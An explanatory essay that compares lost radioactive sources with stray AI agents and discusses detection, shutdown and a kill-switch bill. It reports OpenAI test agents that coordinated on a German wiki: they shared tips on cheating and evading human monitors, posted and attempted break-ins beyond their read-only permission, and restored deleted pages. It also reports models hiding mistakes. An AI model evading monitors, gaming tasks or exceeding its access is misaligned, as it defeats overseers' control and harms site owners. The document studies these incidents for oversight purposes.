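Shielding reduces the count much more. About 6.5 millimetres of lead stops half the gamma rays from caesium-137, so ten times that thickness lets through only about one in a thousand. A strong source can still set off the alarm. The capsule lost in Western Australia, unshielded and two metres from a detector, would produce a dose rate about 4,000 times the natural background. Behind 65 millimetres of lead, it would still produce about four times the background. But many industrial sources sit in heavy housings that protect nearby workers, and a good housing also makes the source harder to detect. The scrap around it absorbs more of the radiation. In 1998 a caesium source got past the detectors at a steelworks in Los Barrios, Spain, and melted in a furnace. Air-monitoring stations as far away as France and Switzerland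 detected the caesium.

Ports can partly make up for this by X-raying containers, because a thick block of lead shows up as a dark patch in the image.

Most alarms have harmless causes. Cat litter, fertiliser and ceramic tiles are slightly radioactive, and so is a driver who has recently had a certain kind of medical scan. An officer therefore follows up with a hand-held instrument that measures the energy of the gamma rays. Gamma rays from caesium-137 have an energy of 662 kiloelectronvolts, and those from the potassium in fertiliser have more than twice as much, so the officer can usually tell the two apart within minutes.

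### The capsule in Western Australia

In January 2023 authorities in Western Australia searched a 1,400-kilometre route for a radioactive capsule 8 millimetres tall and 6 millimetres wide. It came from a gauge that measured the density of iron ore at Rio Tinto's Gudai-Darri mine. Workers packed the gauge on 10 January, and it reached Perth by truck on 16 January. Nobody opened the package until 25 January, when staff found the gauge in pieces and the capsule gone. Vibration had apparently shaken the gauge apart, and the capsule had probably fallen out through an empty bolt hole. The state warned the public on 27 January.

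Finding it by eye would have been nearly hopeless, but its radiation was strong enough to detect from a moving car. Scaling down from the Goiânia source, which contained the same material, gives a dose rate of about 1.7 thousandths of a gray per hour at one metre. At ten metres, the rate would be a hundred times lower but still about 170 times the natural background. A car at 70 kilometres an hour covers 19 metres a second, so the reading would jump for about a second as the car passed. At that speed, one car could cover the whole route in 20 hours.

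On 1 February a search vehicle going at that speed picked up a signal south of the town of Newman. A crew with portable detectors then found the capsule about two metres from the road, and officials checked its serial number to make sure it was the right one.

The search took a week, and the package had sat unopened in Perth for longer than that. The searchers found the capsule quickly because they knew what was missing and which road it had travelled. If it had come from an unregistered gauge, nobody would have searched that road.

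### Caesium in exported shrimp

Indonesian authorities knew of no missing source until the summer of 2025, when American customs officers found caesium-137 in shipping containers that had arrived at the ports of Los Angeles, Houston, Savannah and Miami. On 19 August the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced that it had also found caesium in a sample of frozen breaded shrimp from an Indonesian exporter, PT Bahari Makmur Sejati.

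The sample contained about 68 becquerels (decays per second) per kilogram, far below the 1,200 at which the FDA normally intervenes. Eating a whole kilogram would give a person less radiation from the caesium than they get from natural sources in four hours. The shrimp mattered mainly as a clue, because it shouldn't have picked up any caesium in a properly run plant.

Indonesian investigators traced the contamination to Cikande, an industrial estate west of Jakarta where the exporter had its plant. They suspected that a steelmaker on the estate, PT Peter Metal Technology, had melted scrap containing a caesium source. By October officials had found contamination at 22 factories and had sent nine exposed people for treatment. A register would have helped them little, because melting a source destroys its serial number. At best it could have listed the caesium sources that Indonesian licensees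 couldn't account for, and that list wouldn't have helped if the scrap came from abroad.

All these discoveries were possible because a source emits radiation whether or not its holder cooperates. The holder can shield it with lead but can't switch it off. The energy of the gamma rays also identifies the material, and no one can change that energy to make caesium look like cobalt. The people who found the contamination in the shrimp containers didn't need the steelmaker's help, the exporter's honesty or a suspicion that anything was wrong in Indonesia.

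An AI agent emits nothing comparable to radiation. An idle agent cannot be detected from outside the machine it runs on. When an agent is active, it leaves traces only where it acts, and often only a website's owner can see them. Outsiders are therefore most likely to find agents that write in public, which is how the largest group so far was discovered.

### Agents on a German wiki

After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, Sydney Von Arx (who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale), Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen searched the open internet for other agents. In late August they found thousands of messages on DseWiki, a German site for programmers that anyone can edit, according to Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. The wiki was about 25 years old and had received only about 20 edits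 in the previous decade, according to ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. The four researchers published their report, *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, on 4 September.

Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, picks out the main dates from the report:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
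| 11 May | Agents make test edits on a different old wiki |
| 24 May | Agents start posting collections of links on DseWiki |
| 2 June | A moderator notices and removes what looks like spam |
| 16 June | A surge begins, with about 13,000 edits in a week |
| 22 June | The edits stop |
| 1–2 July | One last burst of edits, on a different topic |

The agents were apparently answering difficult research questions under a time limit, and they left answers for each other. They also exchanged advice on cheating and avoiding human monitors. When the moderator deleted pages, agents made backup copies.

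News reports gave different totals, but these can be reconciled. ICT Business reports about 18,000 posts and nearly 17,000 identified edits. Seetharaman and Satter's "more than 15,000" is a looser count of the edits, and Willison's 13,000 covers only the busiest week. There are probably more posts than edits because one edit can add several messages to a page. The reported durations also depend on what is counted. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* gives six weeks, which fits the 39 days between the first and last edits on DseWiki. Counting from the test edits on the other wiki gives 52 days, close to the two months that some reports mention.

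Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many agents took part. The messages carried 3,700 different names, with about five messages per name on average. But an agent could use several names, and several agents could use the same one, so the number of names gives only a rough estimate of the number of agents.

The moderator who removed the first messages on 2 June was the first outsider known to notice the agents' activity, nine days after they arrived. The moderator reasonably treated the messages as spam but, like the doctors in Goiânia who blamed bad food, saw the effects without knowing the cause. Another three months passed before anyone publicly connected the edits with AI agents. Even if the moderator had guessed correctly, there was no obvious place to report the agents.

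### Where the agents came from

The researchers had four main clues that the agents belonged to OpenAI, and each has a possible innocent explanation:

| Clue | What the researchers found | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Names | About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI | Anyone can type a name |
| Network addresses | About 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses | Azure has many other customers |
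| Visitors | People at addresses tied to OpenAI visited the wiki | Staff may have heard about it from somebody else |
| The halt | The edits stopped abruptly on 22 June | The agents' task may simply have ended |

Together they make a much stronger case than any one alone. A prankster could have rented machines from Azure and given agents names like "OpenAIResearcher", but would also have had to pay for thousands of messages and keep the joke going for weeks on a site that hardly anyone read.

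The order of the visits and the halt also matters, because a visit just before the halt suggests that OpenAI could control the agents, while later visits would show only that it was interested in the wiki. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the activity stopped after the visits, which the researchers took as a sign that OpenAI's staff had found the agents and shut them down. Seetharaman and Satter describe repeated visits by OpenAI employees after the episode. Both accounts can be true if staff came back later to see what had happened.

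The last burst in July makes the halt harder to interpret. Perhaps OpenAI stopped one group of agents and missed another, or a different test started with agents that already used the wiki. Willison suggests that training may have taught the model to return to that site, but OpenAI hadn't confirmed this when he wrote.

Further support for a single operator came on 23 September. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the public records of a web security service contain thousands of requests that appeared to come from agents. Many were for data from the same sources that the wiki agents wanted. This traffic collapsed on the same day as the edits on DseWiki. The wiki's moderator couldn't have caused the collapse in traffic, having no control over the security service.

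By then OpenAI had already confirmed that the wiki agents were its own, which settled the question of origin for DseWiki but not for many of the other sites.

### The volunteer searches

Within hours of the report, people started looking for more sites. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent AI researcher in Germany, gave the published data to his own AI agent and told it to search for the odd names and repeated phrases that the wiki agents had used. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how he and other volunteers gathered in an online group called Swarmchasers. By 10 September they had found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, though most had only a few posts.

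Other groups got different numbers. Satter and Seetharaman, in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, compared the work of six investigators or groups. The software developer Kenneth Russell DeGraff found traces on at least 10 sites, Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI counted 18, and Von Arx's group counted 23. Everyone the reporters spoke to agreed that the true number was above 10. The groups may have used different standards of evidence or counted related sites differently. Von Arx cautioned that every estimate was incomplete.

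The investigators mostly searched for text that appeared on both DseWiki and another site at around the same time, for similar usernames, and for attempts to answer the same obscure questions, such as one about cancer rates in Iowa. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reports that agents exchanged more than 100 messages about the Iowa question through simple text-sharing sites. They also made nearly 30 edits to a high school teacher's chemistry wiki between May and July.

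Some agents left traces without posting messages. Vanderbilt University publishes usage statistics for its web links, which showed tens of thousands of hits on a single campus news address. The hits contained queries for FBI crime statistics and somebody's access key. The agents had used such keys to get data from a public FBI site, not from a private database. DeGraff could find this only because Vanderbilt's statistics were public.

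A text match is good evidence that two sites are connected, but it doesn't prove that the same company's agents wrote on both. DseWiki was public, so another company's agent could have read the messages there and copied a phrase. A match is more convincing if the timing and the question also match. Matches with messages posted after 4 September are much weaker evidence, because by then anyone could download the researchers' data and imitate the agents.

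According to Axios, most of the newly found sites had still not been linked to a company. If that applies to the Swarmchasers' 14 sites, at least eight were unattributed on 10 September. Satter and Seetharaman were more confident and described the agents on the additional sites as OpenAI's. The two accounts probably differ because the reporters weighed the text matches differently. Investigators have since tied more activity to OpenAI, but nobody has published a full list of the sites that remain unexplained.

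Cable and colleagues found three attempts to break into providers of public data: the University of New Mexico's digital library, the website Data USA, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. They linked the attempts on Data USA and the Australian institute to the wiki agents by their targets, tactics and timing, but did not link the attempt on the library. None of the attempts appears to have succeeded, although the records are incomplete. On the day they published, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that OpenAI's agents had got into several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement.

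The same records suggest that this did not begin with the wiki. Cable and colleagues found similar activity from 6 March, when an agent was trying to get Thai drug-enforcement statistics, and weaker signs from November 2025. The most recent example was from 16 September 2026, twelve days after the wiki story broke.

In November, *The Great Escape* (Fetterman, 2026) described the OpenAI-linked activity as fully traceable through public records. That is encouraging, but by then investigators knew what to look for. The records had been public since the spring, and hardly anyone had looked at them.

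### A fleet that called itself Claude

In October the Swarmchasers reported a second large group, which shows how misleading names can be. *We found a Chinese fleet* (Eicher, Elasky and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that ran on the cloud platform of the Chinese company Tencent between 28 September and 8 October. The agents tried to answer everyday questions about places in China using Amap, an online map service, but most of their attempts failed.

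Some of the agents identified themselves as Claude, Anthropic's model. Eicher and colleagues think the agents were probably mistaken, because language models learn from text that other models have written and can pick up the wrong name from it. The volunteers relied instead on technical details of the machines, which were consistent with those of Tencent's own AI division, and on the agents' clocks, which suggested an East Asian time zone.

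The machines are better evidence than the name, but they show only where the agents ran. Tencent's customer records would show for whom.

The volunteers also sent questions to the agents. Nobody can ask a capsule where it came from, but an agent's answers aren't reliable if it gets its own name wrong.

### What OpenAI said and when

Two people familiar with the matter told Seetharaman and Satter that OpenAI officials had learned of the wiki weeks before the report and had kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face attack. If the visitors in June were OpenAI's staff, somebody there knew more than ten weeks before publication. Stan (2026), in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout*, emphasises that no monitoring system caught the agents and that outsiders found them by searching the web. That is true of the public discovery, but it may be unfair to whoever stopped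 the agents in June.

Four people also told Seetharaman and Satter that some OpenAI investigators had wanted to look more widely at such activity but had met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. It said the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and so did not belong in the report on that attack. After the attack, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said OpenAI refused to answer.

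OpenAI confirmed the incident after the report came out. It had treated the Hugging Face attack as a security incident but regarded the wiki as another case of misalignment, in which a model departs from what people intend. It had already published research on such cases, and it argued that the industry had no standard for reporting them. That argument is partly fair. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that a wiki full of agents isn't clearly a security breach or a serious harm under the European code of practice. The European Commission received a report from OpenAI about the wiki but wouldn't say when it arrived.

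The lack of a standard doesn't explain why nobody contacted the people who ran the sites. Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer in Austria, hosts six of the affected wikis, including DseWiki. On 9 September, eleven weeks after the main activity stopped, Satter and Seetharaman reported that OpenAI had not contacted him. DseWiki's operator had spent hours cleaning up. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI said that month that it was still notifying parties its models had affected in less significant ways. It has given no date for notifying DseWiki's operator.

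Telling them in June would have taken OpenAI one email. The moderator would not have had to guess where the messages came from, and other wiki owners might have been able to check their own pages before the last burst in July.

On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing misalignment, along with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour from the previous six months. *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) describes how, in these cases, models that OpenAI was still developing made up data, moved files onto the public internet without permission or hid their mistakes.

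OpenAI published six cases without a newspaper forcing it to, which is an improvement. But the framework is voluntary, so OpenAI can change it, and outsiders can't easily tell which cases it has left out. A radiographer can't decide that a missing source is too minor to report, because the regulator sets the amount that triggers a report. Before the framework appeared, the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, argued that lawmakers should extend the existing transparency laws to cover incidents like this one.

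### Were the agents doing what they were told?

Some people object to calling such agents "rogue". Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American about earlier incidents: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Machine-learning systems have long found shortcuts that technically achieve a goal while defeating its purpose. On this view, the agents had no plans of their own, and the people who wrote the task and set up the test are to blame. Leitner said something similar about the wiki, even though his own sites were affected: the AI was only doing what its makers built it to do, and responsibility lies with "the people and organizations behind it".

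The messages on DseWiki mostly support this. The agents were looking for answers to the questions they had been given, and nothing in the published accounts suggests any other aim. Satter and Seetharaman compare much of the activity on the other sites to spam and say it falls short of hacking.

Mitchell's remark fits the wiki less well than the tests she was discussing, because nobody had asked these agents to hack. The researchers say OpenAI had probably allowed the agents only to read the web, not to post. Cable and colleagues make the same point about the attempted break-ins, which happened while agents were looking for ordinary statistics. An employee who breaks into an office to finish a report on time is also pursuing an assigned task, but the employer and the office's owner would still want to know about the break-in.

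People also disagree about how serious the activity on DseWiki was. The researchers found attempts to tamper with the site. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London considered these attempted hacking, but OpenAI disputed that. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge academic who read some of the messages, compared them to the work of an underground network. The comparison seems too dramatic for messages about Iowa cancer statistics, although a group that shares ways to avoid monitoring would be dangerous if its task were more harmful.

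The dispute matters less for finding stray agents than it may seem. A radioactive source has no intentions, and regulators look for it because it can harm people. Mitchell and Leitner's view does affect what should happen after an agent is found. If the fault lies mainly with the people who set the task, finding the agent is useful only if it leads to them.

### Looking for agents on purpose

The searches in September were improvised, but a website or a regulator could use the same methods routinely. The simplest is to look for unusual traffic. DseWiki normally received two edits a year, so 13,000 in a week, more than one a minute, were easy to spot. Like the gate detector, this method depends on how far the signal rises above the background. English Wikipedia receives well over a million edits a week, so the same 13,000 would add about 1% and might be mistaken for normal variation.

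This may be partly why investigators found the agents mostly on obscure sites. The agents did use such sites, but they are also much easier to notice there, so the list of known sites doesn't show that agents avoid popular ones.

On a busy site, people have to look at what each account does. Agents may work through the night without a break, write faster than anyone can type, or ask the same narrow question hundreds of times. Wikipedia's editors caught and banned an agent called Tom that had been writing articles. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* reports that Tom then complained on its blog about being asked whether it was real enough to have chosen its subjects.

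Editors can reasonably question one suspicious account, but software that checks everyone will make mistakes. Suppose a forum receives 100,000 posts a month from people and 100 from agents that don't identify themselves. A test that catches 90% of the agents' posts and wrongly flags 1% of people's posts will flag 90 posts from agents and 1,000 from people, so only about 8% of the flagged posts will come from agents. On DseWiki, the same test would have wrongly flagged very few posts, because hardly any people posted there.

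Scrapyards also get false alarms, from fertiliser and cat litter, but they have a good second test, a hand-held instrument that measures a fixed property of the material. An agent's behaviour is much easier to alter. A developer can slow the agent down, vary its phrasing or limit it to normal working hours, sometimes just to make it more pleasant to use. Puzzles meant to keep out machines are becoming less useful as models get better at solving them. People may also set off the alarm if they use a screen reader, share an office network with 500 colleagues or polish every post with a chatbot, and banning them does real harm.

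A deeper difficulty is that some messages come from both a person and an agent. A person may write the message and have an agent post it, or tell an agent exactly what to argue. On Moltbook, a forum that opened in January 2026 for AI agents only, outsiders had trouble telling which posts the agents had written on their own initiative and which ones people had told them to write.

Decoys avoid part of the problem because nobody has a legitimate reason to use them, so false alarms are rare. A company can leave a fake password or access key in a file and get an alert when anyone tries it. Some of the agents in the summer used access keys that people had left exposed online, so planted keys might have revealed them sooner. But the alert alone doesn't show whether an agent, an ordinary script or a curious person used the key.

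Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to solve this in 2024 with a decoy server that looked easy to break into. The server's replies contained hidden instructions that a language model would probably follow but a simple script would ignore. The researchers also timed the responses, because a person takes longer than a model to read and act on a message. In about three months they recorded more than 8 million attempts to break in, of which only 8 looked like the work of AI agents. Agents have become far more common since then, so the proportion is a poor guide to current activity. The method also works less well on models that developers have trained, with good reason, to ignore instructions from strangers.

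Decoys find only the agents that visit them. A regulator could check most of the containers entering a country by putting a detector at every major port, because containers have to pass through some entry point. But an agent could visit any of millions of sites on the internet without ever reaching a decoy.

The most useful measure may be for site owners to search their own logs. Von Arx and her colleagues published the data they had collected, so any owner can look for the same names and phrases. Developers could help by publishing the network addresses and typical messages of agents that got loose, as soon as they know of them. Voluntary signatures would help owners exclude honest agents from the search. Large companies have staff who can do this kind of search, but DseWiki had one moderator, who removed the messages by hand while the agents kept posting.

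## Recovering or shutting down what is found

Deleting messages from a wiki does not stop the agents that write them. A crew that finds a stray radioactive source can usually end the immediate danger the same day. They measure its gamma rays to identify the material, use long-handled tools to move it into a shielded container, and lock it in a secure store. Deciding where it will go permanently can then take years.

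### Where old sources go

Returning a source to its supplier is the easiest option. Hospitals and radiographers often hand over the old cobalt or iridium source when they receive a new one, and the supplier may reuse the material. Owners can also wait for iridium-192 to decay. Any source's activity falls about a thousandfold over ten half-lives, which takes two years for iridium-192, 300 years for caesium-137 and more than 4,300 years for americium-241, which drillers use in well-logging gauges.

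Long-lived sources generally need burial. Many caesium and americium sources are so concentrated that the NRC classes them as "Greater-Than-Class-C" waste. The United States has four commercial sites that bury low-level radioactive waste, but GAO found that none could generally accept waste of this class.

The federal government therefore collects many of these sources itself. The Off-Site Source Recovery Program, which the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) funds, removes disused American-made sources that could endanger security or health. Since 1997 it has recovered more than 48,000 sources from 1,770 sites in all 50 states and 29 foreign countries. A federal task force counted only about 6,830 Category 1 and 2 sources among the American recoveries between 2001 and 2022, so most of the recovered sources were probably weaker than Category 2.

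In May 2026 a team from Los Alamos National Laboratory started removing a cobalt-60 source from an old radiotherapy machine in Guatemala, the same kind of machine that scrap workers took apart in Samut Prakan. According to NNSA, the team put the source in a Type B package, which is built to survive severe accidents. The source went to secure storage in the United States, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 33*. NNSA also reports that removing each caesium machine from an American hospital or university takes months to years of planning.

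### Americium with nowhere to go

Some americium sources have no permanent disposal site. The only deep repository in the United States, the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico, is allowed to accept only waste from defence work. The Department of Energy can classify some American-made americium as defence waste, but not foreign americium. American supplies ran out in 2003, so every newer source contains imported material, much of it Russian.

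GAO reported an NNSA estimate that the United States has up to 1,000 foreign Category 3 americium sources, hundreds of them probably past their working life of about 15 years. Drilling firms often buy these sources second-hand, and the serial numbers wear off, so an owner may not know whether a source is foreign. One recycling company told GAO that when it has to refuse a foreign source from a firm that is closing, it sometimes helps the firm sell the source to another driller. In a few cases it couldn't help, and the source stayed with the failing firm.

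Congress has considered the *Foreign Americium Disposal and Storage Act of 2025* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), which addresses the repository's exclusion of Russian americium. In June the NRC (2026) proposed a rule that would allow burial of Greater-Than-Class-C waste at various depths. The deeper options look more useful for foreign americium, because GAO warned that it may not be suitable for burial near the surface.

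### Paying for disposal in advance

Even when a disposal route exists, the price can deter licensees from using it. A broker told GAO that disposing of a Category 2 caesium source might cost $200,000 to $220,000. Some licensees didn't know about such costs when they bought the source. The NRC doesn't make them dispose of a disused source while they continue other licensed work at the site, so keeping it in a locked room is often the cheapest choice. If the licensee later goes bankrupt, there may be nobody left to pay for disposal.

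Free collection by the government also gives owners a reason to delay disposal, as the NRC's *Financial Assurance Requirements for Disposition of Category 1–3 Byproduct Material* (2025) acknowledges. American law requires a financial guarantee for sealed caesium only above 3,700 TBq, the combined radioactivity of about 73 sources like the one in Goiânia. An American clinic with one such source would not have to set any money aside.

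The NRC's staff considered flat guarantees of $1 million for each Category 1 source, $300,000 for Category 2 and $20,000 for Category 3. They rejected these because real costs vary too much within a category. They recommended fixed amounts for common types of device and individual plans for complicated cases, at a total cost of about $44 million over 15 years. But in May 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed a separate change that would reduce the guarantee for most licensees that already need one.

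European law is stricter. The Council of the EU's *Council Directive 2013/59/Euratom* (2013) bars regulators from authorising the use of a high-activity source, broadly one in Categories 1 to 3, until the applicant has made financial provision for managing it safely once it is disused, even if the holder becomes insolvent. It also requires member states to arrange funding for recovering orphan sources, whose holders may be impossible to find.

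Practice has been less consistent than the law. A review of an earlier directive, published on EU Monitor, found that guarantees could be uncertain in a few countries and that several set no limit on how long a holder could store a disused source. Texas, Florida and Oregon do set a limit, generally requiring licensees to dispose of a source after 24 months without use or explain why they need it.

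Money would have removed one reason to leave the caesium machine behind in Goiânia, but the dispute over who owned the building's contents would have remained, and the regulator still wouldn't have known that the clinic had moved.

Cost is a much weaker reason to abandon an AI agent than a radioactive source, because switching an agent off is nearly free and leaving it on usually costs money. People mostly leave agents running because they have forgotten them or don't know what else might stop working. A financial guarantee for an agent would therefore have to cover the damage it might do, which is much harder to estimate than the price of burying a radioactive source.

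### Shutting down an agent

Shutting down a stray agent takes several steps, and different people control each one:

| Step | Who can do it | If the operator is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Save logs, memory and software | Operator, host, model provider, affected sites | Each company can save its own part |
| Cancel credentials | The companies that issued them | They can act once they identify the credential |
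| Stop the instance and its schedule | Operator or host | The host can, if somebody finds the host |
| Cut off the model | Model provider | The provider must work out which customer it is |
| Search for copies | Operator, host, issuers of credentials | Issuers can watch for cancelled credentials |
| Tell the people affected | Operator | The provider or the platform can |

Whether to cut off an agent's access or save the evidence first depends on what the agent is doing. If it is emptying a bank account, the bank should cancel its access first. Otherwise it makes sense to save the evidence first, because part of an agent's state may exist only in the machine's working memory and disappear at shutdown. A host can often copy a virtual machine, including that memory, while it is running.

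Credentials that can create other credentials should be cancelled first, or the agent may make itself a new key. Cancellation doesn't always take effect immediately, because some services check a token's signature and expiry time without confirming with the issuer that it is still valid. If the issuer cancels a token at 10:05 and the token was due to expire at 11:00, such a service will keep accepting it for another 55 minutes.

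Whoever stops the instance also has to stop whatever starts it. OpenClaw reads its checklist every 30 minutes by default, so if somebody ends the current task but leaves the schedule in place, the agent may resume work within half an hour.

The cancelled credentials can then help in the search for copies. If someone tries to use a cancelled credential from an unfamiliar address, a copy may be running there. A lack of attempts is only weak evidence that no copies exist, because a copy may be idle or have other credentials.

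People whose systems the agent changed need to know what it did and when, so that they can undo it. Telling them takes almost no effort but is easy to neglect, as the operator of DseWiki found.

### When the operator is unknown or abroad

While nobody knew who ran MJ Rathbun, a model provider that kept logs and was willing to search them could still have used the text of the agent's blog post to find the customer and cut off access. But to shut the agent down, each provider that the operator claimed to use would have had to do the same.

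American authorities have sometimes removed software from computers without knowing who controlled it. In April 2021 a federal court in Texas let the FBI copy and delete hidden programs that hackers had left on hundreds of American email servers. The FBI could do this because it knew where the programs were and how to send them commands. Doing the same to AI agents would be harder because their operators set them up in different ways, and a mistake could delete a stranger's legitimate work.

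If the machine is abroad, an American court order may have no force there. Through the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime's round-the-clock contact points, one member country can ask another to preserve computer data for at least 60 days. That protects the evidence but doesn't stop the agent. Asking the hosting company directly may be faster, since most hosts forbid abuse in their terms of service and can suspend a customer without a court order. If the host ignores complaints, or the operator runs the agent on a computer at home, the only steps left are those that other companies can take.

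### Agents that organisations forget

An organisation can also lose track of an agent on its own systems. For example, an analyst might set up an agent to read supplier invoices and email her a summary every Monday. She gives it its own key to the accounting system so it can work while she is on holiday. When she leaves in March, the company closes her account but doesn't revoke the agent's key. The agent keeps reading invoices and sending summaries to a mailbox that no longer exists.

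This agent resembles a disused source more than a stolen one, because the company still has it and could switch it off in a minute. NRC officials told GAO that disused sources in storage are not a safety or security concern, since the same rules apply whether or not anyone is using them. But the NRC has also written that sources become more likely to go missing the longer they are disused. The forgotten agent is in some ways worse than a disused source, because it keeps working and an intruder could take it over without anybody noticing.

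A rule like the one in Texas would miss this agent. It signs in every Monday, so software that removes unused accounts would leave it alone. The company would have to find out whether anybody still wants the summaries.

It is unclear how common such agents are. The survey figures on retiring agents come from a vendor, and there seems to be no good independent count.

### Credentials that expire

An agent's closest equivalent to radioactive decay is a credential that expires unless somebody renews it. Both reduce the danger on a known schedule, even if everyone has forgotten about the source or the agent. But decay is gradual and irreversible, while a credential works fully until it expires, and software can renew it indefinitely unless a person has to approve renewals.

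To see how much a person's approval helps, take a company with 400 agents, each with one owner, where 15% of the owners leave every year and nobody takes over their agents. After three years without expiry, the number of agents whose owners have left is

400 × (1 − 0.85³) ≈ 154.

If every owner instead has to confirm each agent every 90 days, an agent lasts on average about 45 days after its owner leaves. About 60 agents lose their owners each year, so at any time the company has roughly

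60 × 45/365 ≈ 7

agents without an owner, assuming that it replaces the ones it loses. The confirmations take some work. At four a year for each of 400 agents and five minutes each, they add up to about 133 hours. The temptation would be to approve them all without looking, and then the company would be back near the first figure.

Expiry can also stop something important. In February 2020 Microsoft Teams went down for several hours because Microsoft had let a security certificate expire. An issuer could reduce this risk by removing permissions in stages. An agent whose owner missed a deadline might lose the right to make payments first, to change files a week later, and to read them after a month. That would be more like radioactive decay, and somebody would probably notice the missing payments before the agent stopped working entirely.

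### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown of the largest AI models, acting through the head of the government's cybersecurity agency. The secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Under the bill, only the Secretary of Homeland Security could issue orders, although Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* suggests that all three could.

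Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, end users' access to it, and suspend a particular account or pattern of use. The secretary could order any of these after a "covered incident," as long as the action was proportionate. Covered incidents include conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage, interference with a lawful shutdown, a model hiding its actions from a monitor, and a loss of control.

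After an order, the company would have to preserve the model and its activity data, tell users how the order might affect them, and confirm that it had complied. Officials could then inspect the company to check. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The request would count as refused if the secretary didn't answer within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

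Ignoring an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. At the higher maximum, a company with the bill's minimum revenue of $500 million a year would lose a year's revenue in 25 days. A company with revenue of $100 million a day might decide it could afford to ignore an order for a while, although the government could also take it to court.

The bill followed the attack on Hugging Face but might not have covered it. Its definition of an incident excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were in a test when they got out. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so an official could argue that the exclusion ended when OpenAI lost control. OpenAI could reply that the attack was still part of "structured testing", a term the bill doesn't define. The bill's gap for models in internal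 testing might also have excluded the main model.

### Objections to the bill

Charles (2026), in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab*, objects that the bill would let the government shut down AI "on a whim". The secretary could act only after an incident, but the bill defines loss of control very broadly, to include a model pursuing any goal its developer or operator did not intend. An agent that cheats on a programming task, as models often have, might qualify. The proportionality requirement would help, but a company would have to comply with an order before contesting it.

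A shutdown can also affect more people than officials intend. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* reports that Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone until the department lifted the restrictions. A shutdown under the bill could likewise cut off a hospital or power company that relied on a model. The secretary would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, and the rules could include slowing a model down or moving its users to an earlier version.

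DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) points out that the government would still depend on the companies' cooperation, and that models might learn to get around a switch. Inspections and fines deal with much of the first problem. The second is harder, because the bill treats sabotage of a shutdown as grounds for ordering another one, and the company would then need a method the model couldn't interfere with, such as cutting power to the servers.

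Supporters reply that the current situation is worse. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told Roll Call that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models. That seems a good argument for requiring companies to be able to do so, though it doesn't show who should be able to order a shutdown.

### Copies the bill would not reach

An order under the bill would work only where the company receiving it controls the machines:

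| Where the model runs | Could an order stop it? |
|---|---|
| On a covered developer's servers | Yes |
| On another large company's servers | Only if that company is also covered and gets its own order |
| On a small hosting company's servers | Probably not, because of the revenue test |
| On a thief's machine | No |
| On the computer of somebody who downloaded it | No |

Rep. Ted Lieu said in an August interview that the AI kill switch bill was urgent because advanced closed models were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). The bill fits those models fairly well, but it would do little about an agent that runs on a downloadable model.

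In November Lieu became chair of the House Democratic caucus. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), he wanted the bill passed before the new Congress takes over in January.

### Who pays when nobody can find the operator

An operator could post a bond, a sum held in reserve for anyone the agent harms. A registrar could match the agent's identifier to the bond and pay the victim from it, even if the victim never learned the operator's name. But this would only help people harmed by agents that carried a registered identifier. MJ Rathbun carried none, and an operator who wants to avoid responsibility is unlikely to post a bond.

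Liability insurance has a similar gap, since it covers only the customers who bought it. It could still be useful for known operators, because an insurer might charge less for an agent with limited permissions and expiring credentials. Insurers would struggle to set prices at first, because they would have few past claims to go by and one faulty model could cause thousands of claims on the same day.

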